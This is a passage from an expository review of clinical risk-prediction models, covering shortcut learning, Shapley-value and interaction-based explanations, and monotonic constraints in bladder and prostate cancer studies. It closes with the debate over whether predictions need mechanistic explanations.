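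The key test applied an ordinary logistic regression with those 11 measurements to 25 people from a different study. The AUC was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.95. Similar models reached 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using the types of cell that had released the DNA. Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over better to new people than those older markers. That may be true, but the interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps heavily with the one for fragment length. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.08.

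Goodfire also tested its final classifier, which combined all three kinds of measurement, on people with Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.51, so the classifier probably doesn't just detect brain degeneration in general. The researchers acknowledge that fragment length may track the disease or may only correlate with a confounder, such as a possible difference in how clinics handled blood samples from patients and healthy volunteers. Validation in larger groups is under way.

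Even so, the hypothesis is more useful than an unexplained prediction, because any laboratory that can measure DNA fragments can test it without access to Pleiades.

### What separated discoveries from shortcuts

High accuracy didn't distinguish real patterns from errors. SHORTKIT-ML cites a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly, while the model that predicted sex from retinal photographs got 21% of outside photographs wrong. A pattern can also be real without being explained. Nobody has fully identified the signal for sex in the retina or race in X-rays, but both predictions still work on new data.

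The most useful evidence came from testing whether a shortcut could explain a model's result. Gichoya and colleagues tried to reproduce their result from body build, diagnoses and other suspected shortcuts alone, and couldn't. Koback and colleagues tested whether the X-ray revealed the clinic, and it did. The ECG network has passed fewer tests of this kind, so it is still unclear how much of its signal is new.

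Published successes are also a selected sample, because null results rarely get publicity. As an invented example, suppose that research groups look for 100 surprising patterns, of which 10 exist. They detect 8 of the real ones, and another 18 look real on held-out data from the same source because the models use shortcuts. If the groups publish only these successes, 18 of the 26 announced discoveries are wrong. If tests at new hospitals then confirm 7 of the 8 real patterns and 2 of the 18 shortcuts, only 2 of the remaining 9 are wrong. A doctor therefore shouldn't put much weight on famous discoveries when her own software produces a surprising shift. Researchers have already tested the famous ones, but the pattern behind her patient's new number may never have been tested outside the hospital where the developers found it.

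## Can explanation methods show what moved the prediction?

When a doctor's software gives a surprising risk prediction, an explanation method can usually show which inputs changed the prediction, and sometimes whether they acted together, but it can't show whether the change was correct. Most of these methods produce an attribution, which divides one prediction among its inputs. The most common kind is the Shapley value, which the popular software package SHAP computes.

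### Dividing a change between inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players. The method starts from the model's average prediction, reveals a patient's inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so the method averages them over every possible order. With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

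φᵢ = (1/M!) × sum over all M! orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs revealed before i in a given order, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

In the earlier example with inputs A and B, the average risk is 20%. It stays at 20% when either input is known alone, and falls to 8% for a patient who has both. There are only two orders:

| Order | Change credited to A | Change credited to B |
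|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 points | −12 points |
| B first, then A | −12 points | 0 points |
| Average | −6 points | −6 points |

The two values add up to the full 12-point fall. But a doctor who reads "A: −6, B: −6" could easily conclude that each factor lowers risk by itself, even though a patient with A but not B has a risk of 32%.

An additive model can produce the same explanation. Suppose the risk is 32% with neither factor, 20% with one and 8% with both. The average is again 20%, knowing only that a patient has one of the factors lowers the expected risk to 14%, and the Shapley values for a patient with both are again −6 and −6. The two models' predictions for a patient who has only A differ by 12 percentage points, but the explanation doesn't show this difference.

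Splitting a joint effect equally seems fair to most people. Lundberg and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, asked 33 people to divide the blame for a made-up "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. Shapley values matched the consensus in all 12 cases, including those where fever and cough had an extra effect together. This agreement makes Shapley values easy to accept, but they still leave out information.

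An attribution also differs from the shift the doctor saw. If she enters A and then B, entering B lowers the prediction by 12 points, but B's Shapley value is −6 because it averages B's effect over all the orders in which she could have entered the facts. If the developers retrained the model, they can subtract each input's old Shapley value from its new one. These differences add up to the shift, apart from any difference between the two models' average predictions.

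SHAP values can also mislead because they are often in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so the same value can mean different changes in probability. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* (Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues, 2026) reports that age moved predictions of high blood pressure by 1.19 log-odds on average, up or down. An increase of that size raises a predicted risk from the model's starting value of 39% to 67%, but raises a risk of 5% only to 15%.

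### Finding interactions

To separate the A and B model from the additive one, we need a measure of what two inputs do together. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values calculate this for one patient:

Φᵢⱼ = sum over S of [|S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!)] × [v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)]

S now runs over all sets of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the joint effect of i and j minus their separate effects. The 2 in the denominator gives half the result to each input.

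With only A and B, the second bracket is 8 − 20 − 20 + 20 = −12, so each input's share of the interaction is −6. Subtracting this share from the input's Shapley value of −6 leaves a main effect of zero, which is correct because neither input changes the prediction alone. In the additive model, the bracket is 8 − 14 − 14 + 20 = 0, so each input's main effect equals its full Shapley value of −6.

In a mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that high blood pressure raised predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. If a younger and an older person both had a blood pressure reading of 180, their ordinary SHAP values for blood pressure would differ, but those values would not show that age was the reason.

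The H-statistic, from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), measures an interaction across a whole data set. Researchers set A to a given value for every patient, leave the other inputs alone, and average the predictions. They do the same for B, and for A and B together, then subtract the overall average from each result. If F stands for these centred averages,

H² = sum of (F_AB − F_A − F_B)² / sum of F_AB²

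where both sums run over the patients. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that their separate effects can't account for. In the A and B model, F_A and F_B are always zero, so H² is 1. In the additive model it is 0.

H² is usually above zero by chance, even without an interaction. To estimate what values chance produces, Friedman and Popescu fit a model that can't form interactions and use its predicted risks to draw an artificial outcome for each patient. They then train the full model on these outcomes, calculate H², and repeat. An H² from the real outcomes that is well above these values suggests that the interaction is more than noise.

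The H-statistic can still be badly wrong. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a test on simulated data in which the statistic missed the real interaction and gave its highest values to pairs of irrelevant inputs. The denominator is a likely cause, because a little noise can make up most of it when two inputs have almost no effect. If only influential interactions matter, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model instead.

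Another approach builds the interactions into the model, as Caruana and colleagues did for pneumonia. An additive model with pairwise terms has the form

log-odds = β₀ + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) + sum of fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

with one curve for each input and one heat map for each selected pair. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), the software fits the curves first and then searches for useful pairs. It also warns that an input's own contribution can change when pairs enter the model, because the same predictions can be divided up in different ways.

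For example, we can describe the A and B model by starting at 8%, adding 24 points for A, adding 24 for B, and subtracting 48 if both are present. Or we can start at 20%, give A and B no effect of their own, and subtract 12 points if both or neither are present, or add 12 if only one is. Both descriptions give identical predictions, but A looks dangerous in the first and irrelevant in the second. The ambiguity disappears here if we require every curve to average zero and every heat map to average zero along each row and column.

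The heat maps can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that they are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against medical or other knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair's effect to a simple smooth bump. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

A doctor who can enter values freely can look for an interaction between two factors, A and B, without any of this software. She needs four predictions for the same patient: with neither factor, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. If B is the new input, she can repeat this with every other input in place of A.

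### How much interactions add

Interactions between inputs usually add little to the overall accuracy of models that use tables of clinical facts. Caruana and colleagues fitted their pneumonia model with and without 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues compared an ordinary tree model with one whose trees had a single split each, so it couldn't combine inputs. *Primary-site variation in recorded metastatic patterns and survival associations* added every interaction between where a rare cancer began and the organs it had reached, then tested the models on later patients. The C-index in the table is the survival-time equivalent of the AUC.

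| Prediction | Measure | Without interactions | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC | 0.854 | 0.857 |
| High blood pressure (Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues) | AUC | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| Survival with a rare cancer | C-index | 0.594 | 0.595 |
| Death within a year, same cancer | AUC | 0.632 | 0.618 |

Other recent results also show small gains. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), nine interaction pairs improved the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by at most 0.4%. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of heart surgery models, describes a comparison in more than 220,000 patients where flexible models reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the established score. Flexible models can also learn curved effects, so interactions may explain only part of that gain.

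Some evidence points the other way. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model on a benchmark of 300 data sets from many fields. They mention, without giving figures, that leaving out pairwise terms made the model worse on every data set they tried, and that adding three-way terms brought no significant improvement in early experiments. A strong interaction can matter a lot. Friedman and Popescu built a three-input interaction into artificial data, and allowing interactions reduced the error in estimating the true relation from 0.43 to 0.18 on their scale.

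These results make it less likely that a hidden combination explains any given surprise, but we can learn little about rare patients from an average gain. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of about 10%, and 1% of patients have a combination that raises their risk to 40%. If the model learned this combination, it would quadruple their predicted risk but remove only about 1% of the overall uncertainty, as measured by p(1 − p).

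### The same numbers on different scales

Whether two factors interact can depend on how we measure risk. Suppose a patient's risk is 5% with neither factor, and each factor multiplies the odds by 4. The risk is then 17.4% with one factor and 45.7% with both.

- In percentage points, each factor adds 12.4 alone, so we would expect 29.8% for both. The actual risk is 16 points higher, which is a positive interaction.
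- In log-odds, each factor adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction.
- In ratios of risks, each factor multiplies the risk by about 3.5, so we would expect about 60% for both. The actual risk is lower, which is a negative interaction.

A simple formula that adds log-odds, such as the Freiburg index, gives each factor a single fixed weight, but the same factor can still change two patients' predictions by different amounts. A doctor who enters the same factor for two patients and sees one prediction rise by 12 points and the other by 28 may therefore mistakenly suspect that the model has learned a special combination.

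To find out what the model learned, she should look for interactions on the scale where it adds its terms. Percentage points are more useful for deciding whom to treat, because they show how many extra people will have the event. Some studies test for interactions on both scales. *Joint association and interaction of lipoprotein(a) and hyperuricemia with long-term outcomes*, a study of patients with a blocked coronary artery, tests separately whether two blood measurements interact when their effects are added and when they are multiplied.

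The interaction between A and B doesn't depend on the scale, because A's effect has opposite directions in patients with and without B. A raises the risk from 8% to 32% in patients without B and lowers it from 32% to 8% in patients with B.

### Correlated inputs

If two inputs nearly always agree, very different models can make the same predictions. Suppose a nurse measures blood pressure twice and gets almost the same reading. One model gives the first reading a weight of 2 and ignores the second. A second model gives each reading a weight of 1. A third gives the first reading a weight of 3 and the second a weight of −1. For a patient whose readings are both one unit above average, the attributions are 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, and the total is always 2.

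Accuracy can't show which model is best as long as the readings agree, but the third explanation makes a high second reading look protective. The same cause could partly explain the negative weight for complicated hypertension.

Correlation between inputs can also lead even a highly accurate model to contain interactions that are absent from the true relation, as Friedman and Popescu point out. Suppose two blood pressure readings are closely correlated and risk rises with the square of one of them. A model can fit the data almost as well with the product of the two readings. The explanation will then correctly show an interaction in the model, although the true relation is a curve in a single input. Friedman and Popescu discourage this by favoring splits on inputs that a tree has already used.

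### How much data an interaction needs

The statistician Andrew Gelman has popularised the claim that estimating an interaction takes 16 times as much data as estimating a main effect. The figure follows from a short calculation, but only under particular assumptions.

Suppose that half of N patients have A and half have B, with a quarter in each combination, and that outcomes have a standard deviation of s in every group. To estimate the average effect of A, researchers compare two halves of the data. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, is

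√(s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2)) = 2s/√N

To estimate the interaction, they compare A's effect in patients with B and in patients without B. This involves four quarters of the data, so the standard error is

√(4 × s²/(N/4)) = 4s/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many patients. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its standard error must be half that of the average effect, which brings the total to 16 times as many patients.

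For example, A might raise risk by 10 percentage points in patients with B and by 6 points in patients without B. The average effect is 8 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 4 points. With an event rate of about 20%, researchers would need about 780 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction.

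The factor of 16 depends on the assumptions. If two characteristics each occur in 10% of patients, independently of each other, only 1% have both, and the factor rises to about 44. But the interaction between A and B is so strong that fewer than 100 patients would be enough to detect it if researchers knew which pair to test. They usually don't, and if they tested all 1,035 pairs in the pneumonia data at the 5% level, they would expect about 52 to look significant even if no interactions were real.

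Real data sets show the same difficulty. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked how consistently the standard method chooses eight feature pairs. Its choices from 400 and 500 samples overlapped by only 60%, so about three of the eight pairs changed. The overlap measures only stability, so the pairs chosen from 500 samples may also be wrong. In *Male Sex, Early Postoperative C-Reactive Protein and Prolonged Hospital Stay*, a study of 724 lung surgery patients, 113 of whom had prolonged stays, three flexible models all ranked patients less well than logistic regression did.

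### Faithful to the model, the data or the world

An explanation method can give an input credit for a prediction even if the model doesn't use that input. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body-mass index, but one version of the Shapley value still gave it credit.

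The two versions differ in how v(S) fills in unknown inputs. The "interventional" version does so without regard to the known inputs. The "observational" version uses values that usually accompany the known inputs, so body-mass index gets credit for what it indicates about waist size.

Suppose a model's score is waist size, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that body-mass index has a correlation of 0.8 with it. A patient is one standard deviation above average on both. The interventional version gives waist size 1 and body-mass index 0. In the observational version, knowing only body-mass index raises the expected score to 0.8, and knowing waist size raises it to 1. Averaging each measurement's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives waist size 0.6 and body-mass index 0.4.

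Chen and colleagues argue that the right explanation method depends on the question. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced up to ten of each applicant's most important inputs with average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they ranked the inputs by the interventional method, so that method is better for finding what would change this model's output. It is also better for a doctor who wants to know which entry changed her patient's predicted risk. However, the interventional method can combine values that never occur together, so it may rely on untested predictions.

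The observational version was better for discovery. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out. A different type of model, which spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well with the interventional version and took seconds to fit instead of hours.

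*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version of Shapley values that depends on which inputs cause which, and shows that the versions can disagree even for a simple linear model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between versions as controversial.

Even an attribution that describes the data accurately can be wrong about what causes the outcome. In the gene experiment, the researchers chose the causes themselves and measured all of them. The pneumonia records, however, don't include treatment, so an attribution that described them perfectly would still show asthma as lowering the risk of death.

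### Suspicious routes and unfamiliar ones

Explanations are most useful for finding mistakes that people can recognise on sight. Lundberg and colleagues took a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they divided the error among the inputs, the contribution of one of the rooms changed sharply at that point. The same method revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed. This method requires known outcomes. Without them, an ordinary attribution can still expose an input that should not be affecting the prediction, for example if most of the change in a patient's predicted risk comes from a patient number or a code that staff add at discharge.

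An unfamiliar route is harder to judge. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025), the researchers simulated hospital patients whose kidney disease had known causes, then trained a model on 20,000 of them. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80 on new patients, but its SHAP values were a poor guide to the causes:

- Older age lowered the predicted risk, although age raised the true risk. The data included only people in hospital, and older people were often there for other reasons.
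- Smoking mattered least, although it was a real cause. It acted through high blood pressure, which the model already knew about.
- Insulin mattered most, although it caused no kidney disease. It revealed which patients had diabetes, which the model had no input for.

Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations describe patterns in the training data and are poor evidence of whether a model makes medical sense. They say the same of simple models that anyone can read, so the problem isn't specific to SHAP. A surprising direction of effect doesn't prove the model is faulty, and its use of age would probably remain useful in similar hospitals.

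This seems right, although the asthma case shows that a surprising direction is still worth investigating. A plausible explanation deserves suspicion too. A doctor might well accept insulin use as a sign of kidney disease, but a patient who stopped taking insulin because of that explanation could be seriously harmed.

In the Chilean blood pressure model, for example, higher LDL ("bad") cholesterol lowered the predicted risk. Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues suggest that treatment may be responsible, because 18.4% of people with high blood pressure took cholesterol-lowering drugs, compared with 4.2% of the others. They didn't test this, and estimation error is also possible. LDL cholesterol was the ninth most important input, but its rank varied from about 7th to 33rd when they refitted the model to 25 resampled data sets. The SHAP value shows how the model used cholesterol, but not whether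 treatment or estimation error is the reason.

Methods meant to give causal explanations need a diagram of what causes what. Carriero and colleagues point out that such a diagram rarely exists for a clinical model with many inputs.

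## Should a prediction that contradicts expert knowledge be rejected?

A prediction that contradicts expert knowledge needs checking, but the contradiction alone isn't a good reason to reject it. The model may be wrong, or the experts may be thinking of a different outcome or of patients who get different treatment.

A recent bladder cancer study shows how hard it is to tell a model error from a real pattern. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used data from BOXIT, a British trial of patients whose cancer had not grown into the bladder muscle. According to *Effects of Bladder Cancer on UK Healthcare Costs*, the trial added the drug celecoxib to standard treatment and found no clear benefit. Of the trial's 472 patients, Abbas and colleagues left out 37 who had no recurrence but were followed for less than two years. The cancer came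 back in 153 (35.2%) of the remaining 435.

The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict recurrence from 18 inputs. For seven of these, European risk guidelines suggested that a higher value should never lower the risk. One was carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive growth in the bladder lining. Another was tumour stage, which is Ta for a tumour confined to the lining and T1 for one that has grown into the layer beneath.

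### Worsening one input at a time

Abbas and colleagues checked the model with a direction test. They took a patient, changed one input to the next-worse value found in the data (for example, from Ta to T1), kept the other 17 inputs fixed, and noted whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this for every patient, each of the seven inputs they tested, and 50 versions of the model trained on different subsets of the patients.

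| Input made worse | How often the predicted risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The test counts every fall, however small, and the last column gives the most extreme case across all patients and versions. The table therefore doesn't show how large a typical fall was.

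The researchers then retrained the model with monotonic constraints on all seven inputs. If f is the predicted risk, a monotonic constraint on input j requires

f(higher value of j, other inputs) ≥ f(lower value of j, same other inputs)

for every combination of the other inputs. The falls disappeared, as they had to. The average AUC was 0.718 without the constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the original model had learned something false, that the usual checks missed it, and that constraints fixed it at no cost.

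The direction test takes little effort, and developers could reasonably run it on any risk model. It is much less clear that the model had learned something false.

### Why the worse cancers came back less often

In the BOXIT data, cancer came back in 45.1% of 204 patients with stage Ta, 28.4% of 183 with T1, and 18.8% of 48 with Tis (carcinoma in situ, which the study ranks as the worst stage). The model's predictions matched this pattern. Logistic regression learned much the same pattern, with a negative weight for carcinoma in situ in all 50 versions and for stage in 41.

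The stage pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, so it is probably either an artifact or a usable pattern. Across all 472 patients, each step up in stage was associated with a 41% lower rate of recurrence (95% interval 23% to 55%). T1 tumours also came back less often than Ta tumours in PHOTO, another British trial.

Abbas and colleagues suspect that treatment is the cause, as in the asthma case. Doctors often treat these cancers with BCG, a weakened bacterium put into the bladder. *BCG+MMC trial* describes it as standard care for high-risk tumours because it reduces recurrence and progression to more advanced disease. If patients with T1 tumours received more BCG, they could have fewer recurrences than those with Ta tumours.

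*Optimal Management for Primary High Grade Ta Bladder Cancer* gives this explanation some support. Among 162 patients treated with BCG, those who continued with maintenance doses had about a quarter the recurrence rate of those who had only the first course. Among patients who had only the first course, the high-risk group did worse than the intermediate-risk group, as doctors would expect. However, all these patients had stage Ta, so the comparison provides little evidence about stage itself. BOXIT can't settle the question either, because it has no measure of treatment intensity separate from disease severity.

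Selection could also explain the pattern. Abbas and colleagues rule this out because the pattern was already there before they excluded the 37 patients, but that only shows that their own exclusion didn't cause it. The trial itself admitted only patients at intermediate or high risk of recurrence. A T1 tumour could be enough for that rating, but a patient with a Ta tumour presumably needed some other reason, such as several tumours or earlier recurrences. The Ta patients in the trial may therefore have been unusually prone to recurrence. The model has inputs for the number of tumours and earlier recurrences, so it can account for some of this, but probably not all.

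Experts may also be thinking of a different outcome from the one being predicted. Abbas and colleagues cite research on patients receiving maintenance BCG, in which previous recurrences and the number of tumours predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. Treatment can also affect the two outcomes differently. *High-Risk Non-Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer* describes a trial of 469 patients in which BCG delayed recurrence more than the drug mitomycin did but made no difference to progression. A doctor is right to believe that T1 tumours are more dangerous than Ta tumours, but she can't infer from this which recur more often after treatment.

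As with asthma, a lower predicted risk for T1 could therefore be correct for treated patients, but withholding BCG because of it could still be dangerous.

### An overall trend can differ from the trend with other inputs fixed

Abbas and colleagues treat the results for number of tumours as their decisive evidence. In the data, recurrence rises with the number of tumours, as expected, yet the model lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of the tests. They argue that the model can't have been reproducing a pattern in the data in this case.

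This doesn't follow, because the direction test holds the other inputs fixed and the overall trend does not. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| | One tumour | Several tumours |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier recurrence | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Earlier recurrence | 50 of 100 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| All patients | 130 of 500 (26%) | 195 of 500 (39%) |

Recurrence is more common overall in patients with several tumours, but when patients with the same history are compared, it is 5 percentage points less common in those with several. A perfectly accurate model would therefore fail the direction test for every patient here.

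For the real model, estimation error is a more likely explanation. The sample-size criteria of Riley and colleagues would require 1,454 patients for a model with 18 inputs, and 435 patients support only about five. Decision trees trained on so few patients tend to produce jagged curves that sometimes dip where the general trend is upwards. So the constraint on the number of tumours may well have removed noise, but this doesn't show that the model was wrong about stage.

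### What the usual checks missed

Equal AUCs can't show which of the two bladder models is better. The researchers measured both on patients from the same trial, who received the same care, so neither figure shows what would happen if doctors treated patients differently. Stage also had very little effect on the AUC. A version with only the five most important inputs, which didn't include stage, reached 0.727, so it isn't surprising that forcing stage's effect in one direction didn't lower the AUC.

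Signed SHAP values showed the reversal, although the study's summary also lists SHAP among the checks that missed it. The correlation between a patient's stage and its SHAP value was −0.85 in the original model and +0.88 in the constrained one. Only the SHAP importance plots missed the reversal, because they show the size of each input's effect without its direction. Stage and carcinoma in situ also weren't among the ten inputs on those plots. A developer who had plotted signed values for all seven inputs would have noticed the reversal.

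### What the constraint did to stage

When a constraint goes against the trend in the data, the closest fit it allows is usually a flat line, with the same prediction at every level of the input. If stage were the only input, an unconstrained model would predict the observed rates of 45.1%, 28.4% and 18.8%. A model whose predictions cannot fall as stage rises would fit best by predicting the overall rate of 35.2% for everyone, which is 10 points too low for Ta patients in this trial and 16 points too high for Tis patients.

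Other inputs in the full model can make up for some of this, but stage lost nearly all its influence. In the constrained model it typically ranked 17th of the 18 inputs, and carcinoma in situ ranked last. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint "silences" these inputs. They argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect, because another clinic may assign treatment differently.

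That is a sensible judgement if nobody knows where the pattern comes from. But the constrained model gives patients with Ta and T1 tumours nearly the same risk if their other inputs match, so it hasn't learned that worse cancer means higher risk, despite what the paper's title might suggest. Some of the original pattern may also remain, because the model still has an input for whether the patient received a first course of treatment.

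For many patients, the choice may hardly matter. The study's two models predicted 27.0% and 28.7% for one 76-year-old with a single small Ta tumour.

### A case where the data mostly agreed with the experts

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used constraints on a much larger data set. They predicted whether 85,432 American prostate cancer patients would be alive ten years after surgery or radiotherapy, and 74.9% were. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. When most agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed the input with a senior clinician. They identified nine inputs for which an increase should never raise predicted survival, including age, several measures of stage, and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA).

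Even when trained on 68,345 patients, the unconstrained model broke these rules. Its survival curves for stage and PSA moved up and down irregularly, including at values that many patients had. The constrained model had smoother curves and the same AUC of 0.77.

To see when constraints help, Vallon and colleagues trained both models on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, where expert knowledge can make up for scarce data. With larger samples, the two were equally accurate. Their predictions for individual patients became more alike as the samples grew, but the difference levelled off instead of disappearing, which is another case of underspecification.

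The researchers also forced all nine inputs to affect the prediction in the opposite direction from what the clinicians expected. This made the model significantly less accurate at every sample size. So the data support the clinicians' expectations taken together, although a few strong inputs, such as age, could account for most of the drop in accuracy.

This reversed test would be useful elsewhere, especially if developers reverse one input at a time. It would probably turn out differently for stage in the BOXIT data, because recurrence there falls as stage rises. The constraints in the prostate study mostly seem to have smoothed out irregularities around a trend that the experts expected and that was present in the data, whereas the constraint on stage in the bladder study forced the model to go against the trend in the data.

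Even well-supported constraints can remove a real pattern. *Comparison of survival in patients with low vs. intermediate prostate-specific antigen concentrations* reports that low PSA goes with a good prognosis in patients with less aggressive, early tumours. But in patients with the most abnormal-looking cells (a Gleason score of 8–10), low PSA goes with advanced disease and a poor prognosis, possibly because very abnormal cancer cells produce less PSA.

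If this is right, survival in the second group improves as PSA rises from low to intermediate. The constraint in the prostate study prevents predicted survival from rising with PSA, whatever the Gleason score, so the model would have to give these patients the same prediction at both levels. It would then miss a real interaction, and its overall AUC might barely change.

### Can doctors tell which model is better?

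Vallon and colleagues also tested whether doctors could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. Six clinicians each compared two SHAP charts, one from each model, for each of 36 patients. Each chart showed the five inputs that mattered most and whether each raised or lowered predicted survival. The clinicians chose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed.

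Clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than guessing. They were about equally confident whichever model they chose. Vallon and colleagues emphasise the more encouraging finding that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations differed more. Each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). But since the overall rate was close to 50%, this also implies that they tended to prefer the unconstrained model when the explanations were similar.

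The experiment was small, only one clinician saw each patient, and SHAP charts don't show what a model would predict at other PSA levels. Still, the results suggest that doctors shouldn't rely on their sense of whether a single explanation looks right. Experts seem more useful when developers ask them in advance which direction they expect a prediction to move, and then test the model against their answers.

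### Does a pattern need a mechanism?

A reversed pattern may pass all the checks even though nobody can explain it. Whether doctors should then use it is part of a wider dispute about medical AI. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the two sides the "Explanation View" and the "Validation View". *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

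Mangalam and Kiyono defend the need for mechanisms. They argue mainly that accuracy describes how a model performed in a particular population. If the patients or their treatment change, someone who knows why the model worked can predict whether it will still work, while everyone else has to test it again. A readable model isn't enough, because a simple formula can also rest on spurious inputs.

Mangalam and Kiyono discuss a hypothetical choice between two models that predict cardiac arrest. One uses five well-understood measurements and detects 75% of cases, while the other combines hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow and detects 85%. Among 200 patients who go on to have an arrest, the second would detect 20 more. Mangalam and Kiyono would accept the second model if serious attempts to build an understandable model that performed as well had failed, the gain was substantial, and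 researchers had systematically probed the model's behaviour. This large concession fits badly with their claim that an opaque model that predicts well is useful only in the way a lucky guess is, since a lucky guess wouldn't keep succeeding on new patients.

The philosopher Alex John London is the best-known defender of the other view. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, he argues that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, and that evidence that it works matters most. Blackman and Veerapen's review gives examples such as lithium, metformin and paracetamol. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they thought removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it didn't.

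One reply in the review is that drug trial results carry over to new hospitals better than algorithms do. In one case, an algorithm for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can anticipate such problems if they know how developers built and tested the algorithm, for example by comparing their own patients with those in the training data. They add that a model with a sensible explanation can still fail elsewhere. This seems right, since an explanation of each prediction would hardly have helped with the poor lighting.

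But for the bladder models, a more important weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a randomised trial of lithium shows what happens to patients when doctors prescribe it, while an AUC only shows how well a model ranks patients under the care they received. Someone who accepts London's argument should therefore want to know what happens when doctors act on the model's predictions, and neither bladder model has been tested this way.

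Some defenders of opaque models add that doctors' own reasoning is opaque, since experienced clinicians pick up cues that they can't describe. Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, give two replies. Doctors presumably think in similar ways, so they may be able to spot a colleague's mistakes, or a machine's, in ways that a machine can't. And a doctor who can't explain a prediction can't properly discuss it with the patient, who then can't give informed consent.

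Giacobbe and colleagues admit that the first reply needs research, and the prostate experiment gives some reason to doubt it. The second reply is a serious reason not to rely on an unexplained prediction, but it doesn't help determine whether the prediction is correct.

They also describe a model that uses routine blood results, such as platelet counts, and whether the patient already carried the fungus *Candida*, to judge whether a bloodstream infection is fungal or bacterial. No doctor in the group could do this from such unspecific results. In more than 12,000 infections, the model detected 70% of the fungal ones, but only 16% of the patients it flagged had one. That is a small improvement on the roughly 10% of all infections that the published figures imply were fungal. Adding these results to an established blood test for the fungus brought no benefit. The pattern may be real, but it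 isn't yet a strong reason to overrule a doctor's judgment.

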